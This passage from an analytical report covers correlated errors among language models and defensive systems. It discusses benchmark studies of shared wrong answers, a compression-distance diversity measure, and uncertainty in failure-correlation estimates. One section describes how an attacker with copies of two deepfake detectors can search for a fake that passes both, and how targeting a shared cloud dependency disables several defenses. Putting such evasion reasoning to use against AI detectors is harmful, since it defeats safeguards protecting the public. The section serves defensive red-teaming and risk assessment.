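| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy went with about 5 more points of agreement. A funder that buys the most accurate model from each of several companies may therefore be choosing models whose errors are unusually alike.

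A Google model and a model from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. A funder could run this kind of test on its suppliers' products and ask the suppliers about any pair that matches so closely. This might reveal a dependency not listed in the contracts.

These percentages cover only questions that both models missed, so they don't measure how often two models are wrong at once and are not beta factors. Agreement on a wrong answer is dangerous when a majority decides, but a funder that needs only one detector to raise an alarm cares whether both missed the fake, even if they gave different reasons. The comparison with random picking also exaggerates the link between models, because models with nothing in common will tend to choose the same wrong option if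 it is especially plausible.

Whole groups of models can also fail on the same question. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on one question all 37 picked the same wrong answer out of nine. Chen later found the same kind of universal failure among 67 newer models. Confidence does not help identify these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model settled on the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it when asked again. But one of these comparisons had only 12 shared wrong answers, too few to rule out chance.

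### Testing a distance against shared errors

The studies so far used labels such as company, tool or language. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, came closer to testing the kind of distance Stirling uses. They measured how much 38 models differed in their ordinary writing, then checked across all 703 pairs whether models that differed more shared fewer errors on other tasks.

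For the writing, they collected about 190,000 answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They calculated one distance from the meaning of the answers, using software that turns each text into a list of numbers. They calculated another with a file-compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. If two answers have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space. With C(x) and C(y) as the compressed lengths of the two answers, and C(xy) as the compressed length of both joined together:

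compression distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together. Their distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If they shared no patterns, they would take about 220 bytes together, and the distance would be about 1.

This distance also picks up trivial differences, such as how often a model uses certain characters. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the order of the bytes in every answer, measured the distances again and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled texts could explain. The remainder reflects the order in which each model arranges its text.

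Every model then took ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, five times each. For each pair, Tieman and Markou calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, and corrected the result for how tempting each question's wrong answers were to the other models. They reported rank correlations, where a negative figure means that more distant pairs shared fewer errors:

| Distance | Held constant | Correlation with shared errors | 95% interval |
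|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Accuracy | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |
| Compression | Accuracy and meaning | −0.216 | −0.309 to −0.122 |
| Meaning | Accuracy | −0.019 | −0.108 to 0.070 |
| Meaning | Accuracy and compression | 0.160 | 0.074 to 0.246 |

Greater compression distance predicted fewer shared errors, and the direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. Distance in meaning, by itself, did not detectably predict shared errors. In the last row, greater distance in meaning predicts more shared errors, but the two distances overlap so heavily that this result describes only the small part of meaning that compression misses.

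This result gives some support to diversity scores, because a general measure of difference, made without a list of dependencies, predicted shared errors on tasks unrelated to the original prompts. But the effect is modest. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5 percent of the remaining variation in rank, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

The result also depended on the choice of distance. Before Tieman and Markou removed the part of the distance that scrambling could explain, more distant pairs shared slightly more errors, so a funder using the raw distance would have tended to choose worse pairs. Stirling's formula accepts any distances, so an assessor who wants the score to be informative about failure should first check the distances against a record of failures.

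A wrong answer on a benchmark is also very different from the failure of a deployed defense. The models worked without tools, staff or other safeguards, and a model that gets a physics question wrong may still be good at spotting a break-in. Benchmarks don't include cloud outages or export orders either. Tieman and Markou say they have not tested whether picking distant models produces a more reliable group.

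### When an attacker chooses the input

None of these tests involved an attacker. In the experiment with AI programmers, a majority vote among three programs with the circle mistake fails on about 419 inputs in a million. But the programs decide whether to shoot down a missile, so an attacker who knew about the mistake and could shape the radar reflections might send only those inputs. The vote would then fail almost every time.

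An attacker who can run many tests doesn't need inside knowledge. Suppose an attacker has copies of the two deepfake detectors with a β of 0.1 and can test unlimited fakes. It would need about 100 attempts on average to find a fake that passes one detector, and about 925 to find one that passes both. If the detectors were independent, it would need 10,000. It could then send the successful fake to thousands of people, and both detectors would miss every copy. A β calculated during the attack would be near 1, even though one calculated from last year's ordinary misses would be 0.1. The attackers GAO described searched in much the same way when they tested malicious code.

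An engineer's best reply is that β depends on the conditions the detectors face and isn't a fixed property of them, just as identical valves have a higher β on a pipe full of sand. The funder should therefore measure β separately under attack, by hiring a red team to play the attacker with a set number of attempts. This test also shows where a second detector helps most. If the attacker has no copies of the detectors and the service blocks an account after 50 attempts, the chance of finding a fake that passes is about 40 percent with one detector and 5 percent with two.

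Attackers can also target what the defenses depend on. In the invented six-defense portfolio, the failure of a randomly chosen dependency stops 1.7 defenses on average, but an attacker who disables the cloud host stops four. An attacker who cares only about biological defenses would disable the sequence database, which would stop both of them. D is 0.33 in every case and can't be used to predict which dependency the attacker will pick.

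Someone who shares Stirling's outlook would answer that the funder can't know this either. The most widely shared dependency may not be the most likely target, because an attacker weighs ease against reward, and a large cloud company probably guards its systems better than a small laboratory guards a database. If the funder protects only the cloud host, the attacker can attack something else. Spreading the defenses over many dissimilar dependencies makes every target less rewarding, without requiring the funder to guess the attacker's plans.

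That is a good argument for reducing the reward from each target, but a weaker one for D, which can rise while four defenses still depend on the cloud host. The widest dependency measures the largest reward directly. It also lets the funder plan cautiously, because an attacker who settles for an easier target will stop no more of the portfolio than losing the widest dependency would.

### How uncertain β is after a few shared failures

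Even without an attacker, a funder's own records will usually contain too little data to give a useful estimate of β. For example, if one detector missed 20 fakes and a second detector missed two of those, the best estimate of β is 2/20, or 10 percent.

To find the range of values that fit this record, a statistician asks which values of β would make it surprising. If β were 1.2 percent, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing two or more shared misses out of 20. If β were 31.7 percent, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. The 95 percent interval runs between those two values. The last column shows what it means for two detectors that each miss one fake in a hundred:

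| Shared misses | Estimate of β | 95% interval | Fakes that pass both, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 22 to 322 |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.2% to 15.0% | 71 to 157 |

With 20 misses, the upper end of the risk range is about 15 times the lower end. Finding that none of the 20 were shared would be only slightly more informative, because β could still be almost 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

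The calculation also assumes that each miss is independent evidence. One bad software update can cause many shared misses in a day, just as a single event disabled nine of SINTEF's level transmitters, and this makes the true uncertainty even larger. Checklists avoid the shortage of data only by relying on expert judgment instead.

D has no such interval, since the assessor calculates it from a complete list of defenses and shares, but the uncertainty lies in the distances instead. Tieman and Markou's results show that a distance can seem reasonable and still have no visible connection to shared errors. Adding up the pairs carefully would not reveal this problem.

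### Data that would settle the dispute

Where funders can test detectors on the same recordings, they should include some made by a red team with a fixed number of attempts, and publish each detector's result on each recording rather than a total. Analysts could then tell failures with a shared cause from failures on hard cases. The samples have to be large, because a detector that misses one fake in a hundred has to be tested on about 20,000 fakes to produce the 200 misses in the second row of the table above.

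For outages, break-ins and government orders, funders would have to pool their incident records. A useful record would list every defense that faced the event, including those that kept working, because β cannot be estimated without knowing which defenses were exposed. It would also state the dependency involved and how long each defense was down. Someone would need to read the records together, as SINTEF's researchers did, to spot shared failures that staff had logged separately.

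The same data could test both methods. Before an exercise, an assessor would record the distance between each pair of defenses and the dependencies they share. Afterward, analysts would check whether the distant pairs failed together less often, after adjusting for each defense's individual failure rate. One government could not do this alone, because the six-defense portfolio contains only three pairs that back each other up. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs and still got a fairly wide interval.

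If general distances between defenses predicted joint failures even among defenses with no known shared dependency, funders would have a reason to pay for disparity itself. If only shared dependencies predicted joint failures, funders would do better to spend the money on tracing suppliers. If neither did, the most likely explanation for joint failures would be that some cases are hard for every defense, and funders would do best to look for those cases before an attacker finds them.
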